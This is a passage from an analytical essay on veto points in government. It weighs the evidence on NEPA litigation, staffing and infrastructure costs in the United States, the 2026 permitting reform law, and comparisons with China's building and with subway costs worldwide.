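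The best voting rule depends on the decision. When a group could take someone's property or restrict their rights, external costs stay high under almost every rule, so a cautious person will want something close to a personal veto. For routine services, the agreement of far fewer people is enough. Buchanan and Tullock treat a simple majority as only one of many possible rules, and probably the best one for very few decisions.

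But a veto over collective action does not protect people from private harms. One of the book's examples is a factory whose smoke soils the neighbors' laundry. If the town needs unanimous consent to restrict smoke, the factory's owner can refuse and keep polluting. Similarly, when a dangerous technology is in private hands, vetoes over legislation guard against bad rules but not against the harms that good rules would have prevented.

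The theory also assumes that people choose the rule without knowing which side of later disputes they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that it has little relevance to a society with permanent, predictable coalitions, one of which is already dominant. The assumption seems not to hold for many local vetoes. Homeowners who support a right to block apartments already know which side they will be on, and the people who would have rented the apartments often live and vote elsewhere.

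### Decisiveness and resoluteness

Another defense of vetoes is that they make promises believable. Haggard and McCubbins, introducing the work of Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins, contrast decisiveness, the ability to make policy decisions, with resoluteness, the ability to stick to them. A larger effective number of vetoes makes a government more resolute, because the players who could have stopped a policy from passing can also stop its repeal, but it also makes the government less decisive. Cox and McCubbins write in *Political Structure and Economic Policy* (2000) that states which reliably provide public goods are typically seen as decisive, administratively capable, and responsive only to broad public interests.

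Cox and McCubbins also expect vetoes to affect what policies contain. Each veto player can demand something in return for consent, so a broad public program picks up local projects, subsidies and tax breaks. The more effective vetoes there are, the more of a program's value goes to particular groups. They don't regard this as pure waste, because local projects may be the cheapest way to win agreement, and even a port that benefits the whole country has to be in somebody's district.

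*Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* (Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein, 2010) disputes the trade-off between decisiveness and resoluteness. It compared countries on how stable their policies are and how well those policies adapt to new circumstances. If the trade-off were general, countries with more stable policies should have adapted less well. The paper found no such pattern after allowing for income, region and legal tradition. Chile, for instance, did better than Argentina on both counts.

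They argue that extra veto players may make policy more adaptable because politicians bargain repeatedly. A government that expects to lose power soon has reason to write its policies into the constitution, where its successors can't revise them even if circumstances change. If more players hold vetoes in every period, each is more likely to have a say in the future and has less need to make policies permanent now.

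The cross-country evidence is weaker than the theory. Competent governments may be better at both adapting their policies and keeping their promises, which would hide a trade-off that each of them still faces. Argentina could have worse policies than Chile for many reasons, and one more veto player could still make its laws harder to change. But the comparison does show that a country can improve on both measures at once, so poor adaptability is not simply a result of keeping promises.

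### Political constraints and investment

Veto points can make a government's promises more believable to investors in projects such as power stations and telephone networks. An investor pays for a power station at the start, recovers the money over decades, and can't move the station if the government turns hostile. A government can therefore promise a fair price for electricity, wait until the station is running, and then cut the price or seize the station. Investors who expect this will stay away or demand very high returns. The promise is safer if several independent players must approve any change in the rules.

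Henisz (2002), in *The Institutional Environment for Infrastructure Investment*, tested this idea on more than a century of data from over 100 countries. A 1999 draft of the paper describes the method in detail. Henisz first built an index of political constraints for each country and year. The index starts with the number of branches that have a veto, counting the executive and the two chambers of the legislature. Following Tsebelis's logic, it falls when the same party controls several branches, since agreement is easier, and it also accounts for divisions within each chamber.

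He then examined when countries first acquired telephones and electricity generation, accounting for region, colonial status, and how long the technology had existed. Adding the index to the model cut its average error in predicting the year of adoption from 16.3 to 13.1 years for telephones and from 9.2 to 7.6 years for electricity. Ten years after the first adoption anywhere, the model predicts a 0.8 percent chance that an independent African country with average constraints has telephones and a 5.0 percent chance that it has electricity generation. With constraints one standard deviation higher, the chances are 2.7 and 9.7 percent.

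This part of the study can't settle much by itself, because Henisz had too few early figures on national income to control for it, and rich countries may have had both more telephones and more checks on their rulers. His other test addresses part of this problem. He followed up to 129 countries for as long as 119 years and measured how fast telephones and generating capacity per person grew after adoption, controlling for income, economic growth, existing infrastructure, and lasting differences between countries. An increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with growth 0.2 percentage points a year faster for telephones and 0.4 points faster for generating capacity. Henisz calls the effect moderate and calculates that it compounds to about 10 percent more telephones and 21 percent more generating capacity after fifty years.

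*The Institutional Environment for Telecommunications Investment* (Henisz and Zelner, 2001) also found that checks on executive discretion affected how fast 147 countries deployed basic telecommunications between 1960 and 1994. The pattern may be less general in electricity. The 1999 draft cites related work by the same two researchers that found constraints helped only where industrial users of electricity had substantial political influence. None of these studies is an experiment, and countries with more checks may differ in ways that no control captures. Still, the results make it hard to argue that veto points generally hinder building.

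They also concern only one kind of veto. Henisz lacked the data to include courts and lower levels of government in the historical index, so it omits vetoes such as a neighbor's right to sue or a county's power to refuse a permit. Those powers make it harder to build the power station but do little to stop a national government from seizing it afterward.

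## The vetocracy argument and American infrastructure

Checks on a national government may reassure a company that wants to build a power station. The vetocracy argument is about the next stage, when the company, or the government itself, tries to build something and other people try to stop it. Its supporters seldom set it out in steps, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Since about 1970, the United States has added many ways to block public action.
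2. These raise the cost of public projects and delay them.
3. They do so more than other causes do.
4. The losses exceed the harm that blocking prevents.
5. So the country should remove some of the ways to block.

Different writers supply different parts of this argument. Fukuyama's *Why American Governments Can't Get Things Done* describes layers of constraint, added since the 1960s, that let companies, unions, homeowners and nonprofit groups stop whatever they disliked. Dunkelman's *Why Nothing Works* attributes this history to a change of mind among progressives, who once wanted strong public authorities and later came to distrust them. In a 2019 article, "The Procedure Fetish", the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley explained why the constraints last. As Fukuyama summarizes it, many people who want an active government also believe that correct procedure makes a government legitimate, so they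 burden it with rules that keep it from doing what they want. Klein and Thompson's *Abundance* focuses on what Americans go without as a result, such as homes and clean energy. Klein's earlier reply to Andreessen also came close to asserting that vetoes matter more than anything else. Fukuyama proposes reducing the number of veto points and giving agencies more authority, with new ways to hold them to account.

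The history is broadly right. As Fukuyama recounts in *The American Interest*, Congress passed more than two dozen major civil rights and environmental laws in the 1960s and 1970s and deliberately let more people sue to enforce them. In *State Capacity for Building Infrastructure* (2024), the Yale law professor Zachary Liscow cites a count of private lawsuits under federal statutes, which rose from 3 per 100,000 people in 1967 to 21 in 1986 and 40 in 2014. The count includes disputes between private parties, such as workers suing employers, so it shows that Americans litigate more but not how often they block public works. Some constraints are older. Federal agencies have had to publish proposed rules and take comments on them since 1946. But the most important change for infrastructure came in 1970, with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA).

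### How an environmental review becomes a lawsuit

NEPA requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they build or approve it. It applies to projects that use federal land or water, need a federal regulator's approval, or receive federal money. That includes essentially all major transportation projects, but may not include a privately funded data center on private land.

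Liscow's *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure* (2025) describes how environmental review works. The agency first decides how much study a project needs. Agencies keep lists of project types that rarely have significant effects and exclude these from further review. If a project's effects are unknown, the agency writes an environmental assessment. This may end in a finding of no significant impact, which lets construction proceed. Otherwise the agency must prepare an environmental impact statement, a detailed study of the project, the plausible alternatives, and the likely effects on people and nature. The public can usually comment along the way.

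NEPA mostly regulates procedure, so an agency may build a destructive highway once it has properly studied the project. But the procedure is strict. In an early case about the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant, a federal appeals court held that agencies must follow it "to the fullest extent possible".

An opponent therefore has to show that the study left something out or reasoned badly, and can't win just by persuading a judge that a highway is a bad idea. Under the rules that applied until December 2026, the opponent had up to six years to sue and needed to show that the agency's failure might harm an interest the law protects. Opponents commonly asked the judge to halt construction while the case was pending. The judge then took what courts call a "hard look" at the agency's record, and could fault the agency for overlooking a single factor. If the opponent won, construction usually had to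 wait at least until the agency had fixed the study. The losing side could appeal.

Opponents can block projects under this system even though they have no formal veto, and agencies defend themselves by writing longer impact statements. Liscow found that a random sample of 50 statements from 1977 and 1978 averaged 414 pages with appendices. Statements from 2013 to 2017 averaged 1,703 pages. E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency, estimates that about 90 percent of the detail is there to reduce the risk of losing in court.

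### Why a blocked government can still regulate

Scott Alexander, who asked in Astral Codex Ten why regulation keeps growing, also asks why vetocracy doesn't limit itself, since a government that can't act should eventually be unable to add new rules. His tentative answer is that people created vetoes to protect the vulnerable from hasty uses of power, and a new rule that restrains an agency or a company looks like more of that protection. On this account, the government can keep adding restrictions, including on itself, while projects that need it to use its power stall.

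That seems right about the politics, and the difference between vetoes over laws and vetoes over projects helps explain how a country can have both many vetoes and a lot of regulation. A statute has to get through Congress once, but a railway has to get past objectors in every town on the route. Vetoes also protect existing statutes from repeal, so rules pile up even if Congress passes few of them. Some of these rules, such as NEPA, create the power to block projects, so more regulation of this kind means more vetoes over projects.

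Private lawsuits also make regulation cheap for the government. Fukuyama points out that the United States leaves much of its enforcement to citizens who sue, while most other modern democracies use officials. In the early 1970s, for instance, federal courts found that children with special needs had a right to suitable education. Congress turned the finding into a broad mandate in 1974 and left its interpretation largely to judges. The programs then grew enormously in size and cost, extending the government's reach without adding much to its administrative capacity.

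Rules for private parties also face opposition. A major federal rule can attract hundreds of thousands of comments, and people can sue the agency if they think it ignored theirs. In fields where Congress has not passed a statute, such as frontier AI, there are also no statutory rules to accumulate.

### What happened to the Interstates

The best evidence that blocking raises costs comes from the Interstate highways. Liscow and the economist Leah Brooks found that, after inflation, a new mile cost more than three times as much in the 1980s as in the 1960s. Between 1958 and 1963, the average mile cost $8.5 million in 2016 dollars. The country built more or less the same thing for decades, which makes costs comparable over time.

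Changes in construction pay and the price of materials don't account for the increase. Brooks and Liscow found that a shift over time from easy stretches to more expensive places doesn't explain it either.

From about 1970, highways had more curves, possibly to avoid landowners who would resist, and builders put up more sound walls. Brooks and Liscow link the increase in costs to the rise of "citizen voice", their term for a combination of new statutes, new court doctrines and better organized citizens. Before 1970, a community's median family income was unrelated to the cost of its highways. Afterward, richer communities got more expensive highways, as one would expect if people needed money and lawyers to use the new powers.

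Builders finished the earlier sections of Interstate 696, outside Detroit, cheaply and quickly in the 1960s. Opponents challenged the last section under NEPA, and it cost several times as much. In Statecraft's podcast interview *What Is America’s Infrastructure Cost Problem?*, Liscow says that to end the lawsuits, the government put the road below ground level, added sound walls and built parks on top, in an area with no great need for open space. He thinks cash payments and a footbridge might have satisfied the neighbors for far less.

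None of this proves that NEPA tripled the cost of highways. The statute, the court doctrines and the activism arrived across the whole country at about the same time, so no states without them can serve as a comparison. Americans were also getting richer, and richer people may pay for quieter roads whether or not anyone can sue. Liscow concedes that the cause is hard to establish. Some of the extra money also paid for things that nearby residents value highly, such as sound walls.

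### Years of review and years in court

In a data set of 5,165 environmental impact statements, the average preparation time rose from about 3.4 years in the late 1990s to about 4.8 years around 2020, then fell to 4.2 years in 2022. The often-quoted average of four years or more therefore describes reviews that ended by 2022. In 2023 Congress set deadlines of two years for a full statement and one year for a shorter assessment, and let applicants ask a court to enforce them. The average for newer reviews should be lower if agencies meet those deadlines, but they need enough staff to do so.

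Lawsuits come on top of this. The legal scholars David Adelman and Robert Glicksman studied about 200 NEPA cases from George W. Bush's presidency and found a median length of 23 months. A tenth of the cases took more than five years.

| Result of the lawsuit | Half end within | Three quarters end within |
|---|---|---|
| **Government wins** | 18 months | 3 years |
| **Opponent wins at least one claim** | 2.5 years | about 4.3 years |

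These figures are old and leave out appeals, and estimates vary. Liscow's essay *The law and economics of permitting* (2025) gives medians of one year for suits that fail and two years for suits that succeed. By his count, the government won about 62 percent of cases between 2001 and 2013. But an opponent who loses after 18 months has still delayed the project by that long, which may be enough to win a concession such as a park or to kill the project.

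Defenders of NEPA reply that few projects go through a full review or a lawsuit. From 2010 to 2018, agencies completed an average of 142 full impact statements a year, compared with about 9,300 shorter assessments, and they exclude many other projects from both. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson found that many of the large infrastructure projects in their sample never went to court.

This is a good reply to the claim that NEPA slows American government in general. It is less persuasive about large infrastructure, because the 142 statements typically cover the biggest projects. A count of lawsuits also leaves out projects that were redesigned or never proposed for fear of a lawsuit.

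### Thin staffs and few bidders

The claim that blocking matters more than other causes of high costs is much harder to defend. Liscow has written extensively about NEPA, but he told Statecraft that it gets more attention than it deserves, at least in transportation, and admitted to being "part of the problem". He divides the causes into permitting and litigation, procurement rules, personnel, and poor data, and says he can't put exact percentages on each. New York's subway tunnels cost more per mile than any others in the world, but he doesn't think environmental lawsuits are the main reason.

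Private contractors do the physical work on American roads, but public engineers choose the project, write the contract and supervise the builder. Between 1997 and 2020, state highway departments lost about 40,000 employees, a fifth of the total. Over roughly the same period, public spending on infrastructure construction rose by more than 40 percent after inflation.

Liscow, William Nober and Cailin Slattery surveyed state officials and highway contractors in 2023. They found that 89 percent of officials thought their departments were understaffed, and 59 percent of contractors agreed. Across states, one extra highway employee per thousand residents was associated with 26 percent lower costs per mile. Of the survey answers, heavy use of outside consultants had the strongest correlation with high costs.

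The same three researchers later studied individual engineers in California. When an extra 1 percent of the state's engineers retired, costs rose by 4.5 percent. Competition among bidders may be part of the reason, because good engineers made the most difference where competition was weakest. A typical contract attracts only three bidders, and states do almost nothing to find more. Contract documents are often hundreds of pages long, even for repaving a road, and states with longer documents pay more. Repaving seldom gives grounds for a lawsuit, so environmental litigation is unlikely to explain those differences.

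Some of this evidence is weak. A badly governed state may have both few engineers and expensive roads, without one causing the other. The survey respondents also had a stake in the answers. Most contractors, for example, blamed cost overruns on the departments' planning, and the departments disagreed. The California retirements are stronger evidence, because an engineer's decision to retire probably has little to do with what the next road will cost.

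California's high-speed railway shows how thin staffing can raise the cost of a large project. The state started construction before it had acquired the necessary land or arranged to move pipes and cables, and the mistake cost more than $600 million. In 2018 auditors traced such decisions to contract managers who had other jobs and to the state's habit of leaving oversight to consultants.

Supporters of the vetocracy argument could answer that too much procedure causes poor staffing. Cleveland's transit agency, for example, lost applicants during a hiring process that had 86 steps and took five months on average. This is a fair point, but it calls for a different remedy, because taking away a neighbor's right to sue would not simplify hiring. Understaffing also causes some of the delay that people blame on NEPA. The federal council that coordinates permits across agencies had six permanent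 employees in 2020.

### Weighing losses against harm prevented

Nobody has compared the total harm that blocking causes with the total harm it prevents, so the claim that it causes more is partly a judgment about values. In the 1950s, officials built highways through city neighborhoods with little consultation. After NEPA passed, the government was much less likely to carry out its old plans for inner-city highways, though Liscow cautions that NEPA was not necessarily the reason. NEPA has stopped some fossil fuel projects, and it requires officials to explain their decisions on the record.

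Liscow argues that the present system serves its own purposes badly. Rich people are best able to use it, while poorer people lose the most when nobody builds a bus line. Solar, wind and batteries made up 95 percent of the capacity waiting to join the grid, so delay now often harms the environment. The United States ranks only around the 25th percentile of rich countries on a general index of environmental performance. The index reflects much besides permits, but the ranking suggests that American procedure hasn't produced exceptional results.

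According to Alexander, politicians might create too many vetoes because journalists can interview the victims of a harmful government action, while hardly anyone notices when a government fails to do something useful. But the benefits of vetoes can also go unnoticed. A neighborhood that an environmental review saved from a highway looks like any other, and its residents may not know it was ever at risk.

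The case for cutting back veto points is strongest for projects like transit and power lines, where delay is expensive and the likely damage is local. It gets weaker as the possible harm gets larger and harder to reverse.

### Power to decide and capacity to plan

Someone who accepts all four premises still has to choose which vetoes to remove. Liscow's *Getting Infrastructure Built* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, distinguishes the executive's power to decide, which is low where judges can easily overturn its decisions, from its capacity to plan, which depends on staff, information and coordination between agencies. Liscow thinks the United States is low on both.

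He proposes raising power and capacity together, which he calls a "green bargain". Opponents would lose some of their power to sue after a decision, and the public would get better planning and a larger say beforehand. More power alone could lead to projects like the highways of the 1950s, and excellent plans could still spend years in court if only capacity increased.

Liscow would increase the power to decide by having courts overlook errors that were unlikely to have changed the outcome. German courts use a similar standard. He would also make it harder for judges to halt construction during a lawsuit, and would rely more on payment for damage afterward. For example, Tesla started building its factory near Berlin under a provisional permit that required it to pay for any environmental damage. A more unusual proposal would end NEPA lawsuits over a project once a state legislature had approved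 it, perhaps with a majority of each party in favor.

To increase capacity, he would hire more and better planners, collect proper data on costs and delays, and let agencies consult everyone a project affects, including those who would benefit from it. He would not let anyone sue over the quality of this consultation, because lawsuits would give opponents a new way to delay projects.

The package is sensible, but opponents who accept it would give up a durable legal right in exchange for a planning budget that Congress can cut in any year. They would need a new law to get the right back. Liscow acknowledges a related risk that too much reform could weaken the courts' ability to restrain abuses by the executive.

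### The Supreme Court and Congress cut back

The rules began to change before Congress acted. In May 2025, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. A lower court had faulted the federal review for neglecting the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court ruled that the agency did not have to study those separate activities, and it told judges to defer to agencies about how much a review should cover. Liscow welcomed the deference but still wanted legislation, because he found few specifics in the ruling beyond the facts of the case.

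Congress had been trying to reform permitting for years. A 2023 proposal by Senator Joe Manchin would have given opponents 150 days to sue. Inside Climate News' *As Congress Takes a New Swing at Bipartisan Permitting Reform* describes the SPEED Act, a House bill that would also have changed NEPA significantly. Four senators, two from each party, then wrote the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. When Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, Law360's *Senate Permitting Bill May Sink Beneath Blue Wave* reported that the bill's chances had "plummeted". But the Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, the House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, and President Trump signed it two days later. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) calls it the biggest overhaul of the federal permitting process in decades.

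Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) describes the main changes to lawsuits, as does *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*, a guide by More Than Just Parks, which opposed the bill.

| | Before | Under the new law |
|---|---|---|
| **Time to sue** | Up to six years | 150 days |
| **Who can sue** | People with a protected interest that the agency's failure might harm | Only those who commented during the review |
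| **Where the case starts** | Usually a district court | A federal appeals court |
| **If the review is flawed** | A judge could cancel the approval | The approval stands while the agency corrects the review |

The law also narrows what the reviews cover. Agencies must drop alternatives that don't meet the goals of the project's sponsor, and they don't have to consider research published after a review begins.

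These changes closely resemble the half of Liscow's bargain that limits litigation, but the other half is less visible in them. In *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists argued that Congress also had to authorize and then appropriate enough money to restore the agencies' capacity. Agencies have until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their procedures.

The most serious objection is to the limit on what courts can do. If a judge can only ask for a corrected study while construction continues, an agency has little to lose by writing a bad one. Sankar (2026), in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, argues that the law will be "virtually impossible to enforce", especially against officials who act in bad faith. Seventeen state attorneys general also raised legal concerns. But the climate advocacy group C2ES Action (2026) cites modeling it helped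 commission that predicts more clean energy, lower electricity prices and lower emissions. Both predictions could come true. Lawyers also told Law360, in *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push*, that starting cases in the appeals courts won't necessarily produce faster results.

The new law removes veto points and also limits the government's power to reverse its approvals. Once a project with a non-federal sponsor has all its federal permits, an agency generally can't revoke them or make major changes to them, with exceptions for cases such as fraud. If a court finds that an agency interfered in bad faith, the government owes the developer 25 to 50 percent of its development and construction costs. Energy developers can also sue over a pattern of deliberate delays or bad-faith denials against their type of project, and if they win, they receive 50 to 100 percent of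 expected construction costs.

This is what Cox and McCubbins call resoluteness. It protects wind farms and oil pipelines equally from presidents who dislike them. Congress has made it easier to build and harder for a later government to restrain what companies are building, partly by allowing more lawsuits.

The law's passage counts against the more pessimistic versions of the vetocracy argument. In 2013 Fukuyama thought the United States was unlikely to get stronger ways of forcing collective decisions without a systemic crisis, and Alexander argued that veto points are often added and never removed. Tsebelis's model may explain how the bill passed. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, one of its Democratic authors, wanted more renewable energy, which Trump has not been keen to support, as Portuondo (2026) reports in *Trump signs permitting bill into law*. But both preferred faster permits to the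 existing rules, so they could agree to change those rules without agreeing on what to build.

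## How China and other countries build

American writers who want to remove veto points often cite China. The best-known recent comparison is *Breakneck* (2025), by Dan Wang, a technology analyst who lived in China from 2017 to 2023. Wang calls China an "engineering state", which applies brute force to physical and social problems alike, and the United States a "lawyerly society", which uses legal process to block almost everything, good and bad. If he is right, a country may have to choose between building quickly and letting people object.

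### The engineering state

Wang's best evidence is how much China has built. In *Empire of Engineers* (2025), an excerpt from the book, he reports that since 1980 the country has built highways equal to twice the length of the American system, a high-speed rail network 20 times as extensive as Japan's, and almost as much solar and wind capacity as the rest of the world combined. Wealth can't explain this. After cycling for five days from Guiyang to Chongqing in 2021, Wang judged that Guizhou, China's fourth-poorest province, had much better infrastructure than California or New York. His judgment is a traveler's impression, which is weaker evidence than the construction figures.

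Wang connects this record to the training of each country's leaders. In 2002 all nine members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the top body of the Communist Party, had trained as engineers, and the general secretary, Hu Jintao, had spent a decade building dams. In America, the easiest way into the top ranks of government is through an elite law school. Wang thinks each elite uses the tools it knows. In their recent rivalry, the United States has relied on tariffs and sanctions, while China has built better cars and bigger power plants. He also thinks the American system works well mostly for the wealthy and well-connected, which fits Brooks and Liscow's finding that richer communities got more expensive highways after 1970.

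The claim about engineers is the weakest part of the argument. Clark Aoqi Wu's critical review, *Engineers, Lawyers, and the Costs of ‘Building’*, cites a count in which engineers fell from 70 percent of the Politburo in 2002 to 20 percent in 2017, then rose to 33 percent in 2022. China kept building railways quickly throughout, so its leaders' degrees can't matter very much. The Sling's *On the Optimal Ratio of Engineers to Lawyers* points out that Abraham Lincoln, under whom the transcontinental railroad began, and Franklin Roosevelt, the greatest builder among the presidents, were both lawyers.

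Wang says his contrast is not a grand theory. It describes the two states' behavior better than it explains it.

### Why China builds quickly

Suppose a Chinese city wants a new railway station with a business district around it. The state owns urban land, and village collectives own most rural land, which the city can requisition. The city pays the villagers compensation, leases the land to developers for much more, and borrows from state banks against the expected income. The officials in charge hope for promotion, which has long depended heavily on economic growth, and they may have only a few years in the post to show results.

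A villager who thinks the compensation is too low has little recourse. Wang writes that citizens have limited scope to challenge the government, that nobody can sue the Communist Party, and that courts have plenty of discretion to get rid of a case.

Repetition also helps Chinese railway builders, who use standard designs and carry most high-speed track on viaducts, whose beams they can cast in yards beside the line and lift into place. Viaducts take up less farmland and need less design work than track on the ground, but they use much more concrete. The transit researcher Alon Levy finds on the blog Pedestrian Observations that Chinese high-speed lines cost more per kilometer than European ones after adjusting for price levels, because European builders put most of their track on the ground. China's advantage in railways is therefore in speed and scale, which it achieves at a higher cost.

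A democracy could copy the standard designs and perhaps the steady credit, but taking land with so little right of appeal would make it a different kind of state.

The incentives that make officials build quickly also lead to waste. A mayor who is promoted for visible projects has little reason to ask whether anyone will use them, and the debts may fall due after he has moved on. Finishing a district on time is therefore weaker evidence of state capacity than it looks if the district stays empty. Wu describes periodic overbuilding and local governments that depend on land sales, which leaves them exposed when property prices fall. Officials who fear punishment for bad news also hide failures, so the planners above them repeat their mistakes. Wang agrees that China's railways and bridges carry enormous debts that slow the wider economy.

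### The same method applied to people

Much of *Breakneck* is about Chinese leaders treating the population as an engineering problem. In 1980 the central government limited most families to one child. According to a review in The Wire, an Indian news site, Wang traces the policy to Song Jian, a missile scientist who believed that the state could steer a population as predictably as a rocket. Officials enforced the limit with mass sterilizations and forced abortions. Wang calls the campaign at its peak in the 1980s one of "rural terror". The campaign also hastened the decline in China's population.

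According to The Sling, the book argues that only an engineering state could have done this. China had a bureaucracy large enough to enforce the limit and no civil society strong enough to fight it in the courts. In Mann's terms, the government combined infrastructural and despotic power.

Under the zero-Covid policy, the government built hospitals very quickly and also confined millions of people in Wuhan, Xi'an and Shanghai to their homes for weeks. Wang, who lived through the lockdowns of 2022, credits the state with running cities well and spreading material benefits widely, but thinks a government can be too efficient when citizens have no say in what it does.

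Wang writes that engineers who see a plan failing switch direction with no loss of speed. Having few veto players sometimes makes this possible, as when China dropped zero-Covid within weeks at the end of 2022. But if a government is unaccountable, nobody outside it can make it abandon a mistake, and China's one-child policy lasted 35 years.

Sudden changes of policy also do harm. In 2021 Beijing pushed indebted property developers into distress, which set off a long slump. Around the same time it cracked down on technology companies such as Didi and Ant Group, which erased a trillion dollars of market value in a few months and frightened investors. Henisz's index of political constraints measures how well a country is protected against such sudden changes.

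### Who can block a project in China

Chinese ministries and provinces bargain over large projects, and a ministry generally can't give orders to a province of the same rank, so it is only roughly true that, as Wang says, the system permits only the 24 men of the Politburo to do politics. The Three Gorges Dam on the Yangtze was disputed for decades, partly because it would flood land upstream while most of the flood protection would go to areas downstream. Chongqing, an inland port, pressed for a deeper reservoir so that bigger ships could reach it, and largely got one. In 1992, about a third of the delegates to the national legislature, which normally approves everything almost unanimously, declined to vote for the project.

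Ordinary residents in China have no veto over a factory, but they have occasionally stopped one. In 2007 the coastal city of Xiamen was due to get a plant for paraxylene, a chemical used to make polyester, close to a residential district. National regulators had approved it. In March, Zhao Yufen, a chemist at Xiamen University, and more than a hundred other members of a national advisory body petitioned to have the plant moved. In late May, text messages warning of the danger spread through the city. The local government suspended the project on May 30, but thousands of people still marched on June 1 and 2. They called it a "stroll" because the authorities were unlikely to permit a protest.

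The government then commissioned a wider environmental review and held public hearings in December, at which most speakers opposed the plant. The developers instead built it on the Gulei peninsula in the neighboring city of Zhangzhou, where it had explosions in 2013 and 2015.

The protesters in Xiamen blocked the plant without having to win a lawsuit. They had allies inside the state, and officials who hope for promotion have good reason to avoid disorder in their own city. But only people whom officials notice have this kind of power, and the plant went to a poorer, less visible place. In the United States, the residents of a fishing village would at least have had the right to sue.

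Wu adds that protests, land disputes and shortages of money have slowed or reshaped other Chinese projects, and that only a small share of such conflicts end in protracted litigation. One that did concerned a dam that threatened the habitat of the endangered green peafowl, and in 2020 a court in Yunnan ordered work on it to stop. Wang describes quieter resistance, in which people stall or pretend not to understand a rule. China has fewer legal ways to block a project than America does, but it does have some blocking power.

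### What a kilometer of subway costs

Comparing similar projects under different governments helps show whether law prevents building. Subways suit this comparison because they are so expensive that journalists and officials report what each one cost. The Transit Costs Project, a research group at New York University, has gathered these figures from official plans, trade journals and news media. By February 2026, according to its page *What the data is telling us*, its database covered 1,020 phases of 755 lines in 60 countries, with an average cost of about $252 million per kilometer.

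The researchers leave out the trains and sales taxes where they can. They convert each cost to dollars at purchasing power parity, which allows for the fact that a dollar's worth of local currency buys more in some countries than in others, and then adjust for American inflation. Levy, Goldwyn and colleagues (2025), in *Construction costs of urban rail projects worldwide*, give the calculation:

cost per km = cost × PPP rate × inflation index ÷ length

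Milan's Line 4, for example, cost about €1.70 billion, excluding trains. Multiplying by 1.3 for price levels and 1.19 for inflation gives $2.63 billion in 2023 dollars, or $173 million for each of its 15.2 kilometers.

The table gives two sets of comparisons from this research. *Why and How to Reduce Construction Costs* (Chitti, Ensari and colleagues, 2023) sorts subways into broad cost bands. Liscow uses the project's data to rank 28 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, by the cost of urban rail. His averages include more above-ground track, which is cheaper.

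| | Typical subway, per km (Chitti and colleagues) | Urban rail, cheapest first (Liscow) |
|---|---|---|
| **South Korea** | No band given | 2nd of 28, about $90 million |
| **Spain** | $150–200 million | 3rd, about $90 million |
| **Italy** | $150–200 million | 10th |
| **France** | $250–350 million | 15th |
| **China** | $250–350 million | Not in the OECD |
| **United States** | Over $600 million | 24th, about $560 million |

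These numbers are rough, because the database includes only some of each country's lines, and a kilometer with three deep stations isn't directly comparable to a kilometer with one shallow station. The Transit Costs Project uses them mainly to spot outliers worth studying. But no plausible correction would close a gap of three to six times. Correcting for tunnels would widen it, because only 37 percent of the American track runs underground. The first phase of Los Angeles's Purple Line extension, which is all tunnel, cost about $540 million per kilometer in 2023 dollars, while a second phase of Seoul's Sinbundang line, also all tunnel, cost about $157 million.

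China builds subways fast and in great numbers, but its costs are in the middle, level with France's. Its most expensive line in the database, in Shanghai, cost $604 million per kilometer. South Korea, Spain and Italy do best, and all three are democracies with independent courts and environmental review laws. Liscow notes that Italy is the only sizable European country with more lawyers per person than the United States. The Sling warns that such counts are hard to compare because some countries leave out judges and prosecutors, but the counts don't support the idea that lawyers as such make subways expensive.

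Authoritarian government doesn't seem to help much either. Pedestrian Observations' *The Role of Local Expertise in Construction Costs* (2018) finds that, among developed countries, authoritarian states build no more efficiently than others. Singapore's government faces few domestic vetoes, but its two most recent big subway lines cost over $780 million per kilometer.

Legal constraints can also change what a country builds without stopping it from building. According to research cited by the Transit Costs Project, Japan relied on railways in its biggest cities after World War II because land was expensive and property rights were so strong that the government could not clear wide paths for freeways, as American cities did.

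A defender of the vetocracy argument could reply that the kind of law is what matters, since a country may have plenty of courts and still give objectors fewer grounds to sue or less time to do so. This is reasonable and close to what Liscow proposes, but it replaces the choice between engineers and lawyers with a question about how to design a review. The cost data can't show how much of the difference comes from that design, because the database records tunnels and stations but not lawsuits.

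### Why New York pays so much

The researchers have better evidence on the most expensive case, the first phase of New York's Second Avenue Subway, which cost 8 to 12 times as much as a comparable project in their low-cost cities. They broke down its cost and attributed the difference to five causes whose effects multiply.

| Cause | Multiplies the cost by |
|---|---|
| Oversized stations, at least twice as long as their platforms | 2.06 |
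| Custom equipment and finishes, with two escalator contractors for three stations | 1.35 |
| Too many workers and supervisors for the same tasks | 1.5 |
| Contracts that push risk onto builders, who then bid higher | 1.85 |
| Expensive outside design and management | 1.2 |

The product is about 9.3. The Transit Costs Project warns against taking that figure too literally, since the labor factor alone could be between 1.3 and 1.7.

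No environmental lawsuits appear on the list, and the researchers think New York could cut its costs to Italian levels without large changes in the law. But several of the causes involve veto power. Utility companies insisted on having their own supervisors in the tunnel at the transit agency's expense, according to Chitti and colleagues, and managers see the unions as a veto point even over customs that no contract requires. Limiting the time to sue under NEPA would not affect these vetoes, because they belong to people inside the project or closely connected to it.

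New York's subway costs were also high before NEPA. In 2022 dollars, a kilometer of subway cost about $180 million in New York in the 1930s, compared with about $40 million in Paris and London. New York's cost rose to about $350 million per kilometer after the Second World War. The rise of citizen lawsuits around 1970 may help explain why costs kept climbing, but it can't explain why New York already paid more than Paris and London a generation earlier.

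London, by contrast, became expensive to build in only between the 1970s and the 1990s, followed by Hong Kong, Canada and Singapore. The researchers blame a style of contracting that hands planning, supervision and risk to private firms, and that spread among English-speaking governments. They concede that they can't prove it, and those places share other things, including a legal tradition. But London had that tradition long before 1970, so it doesn't easily explain why costs rose when they did.

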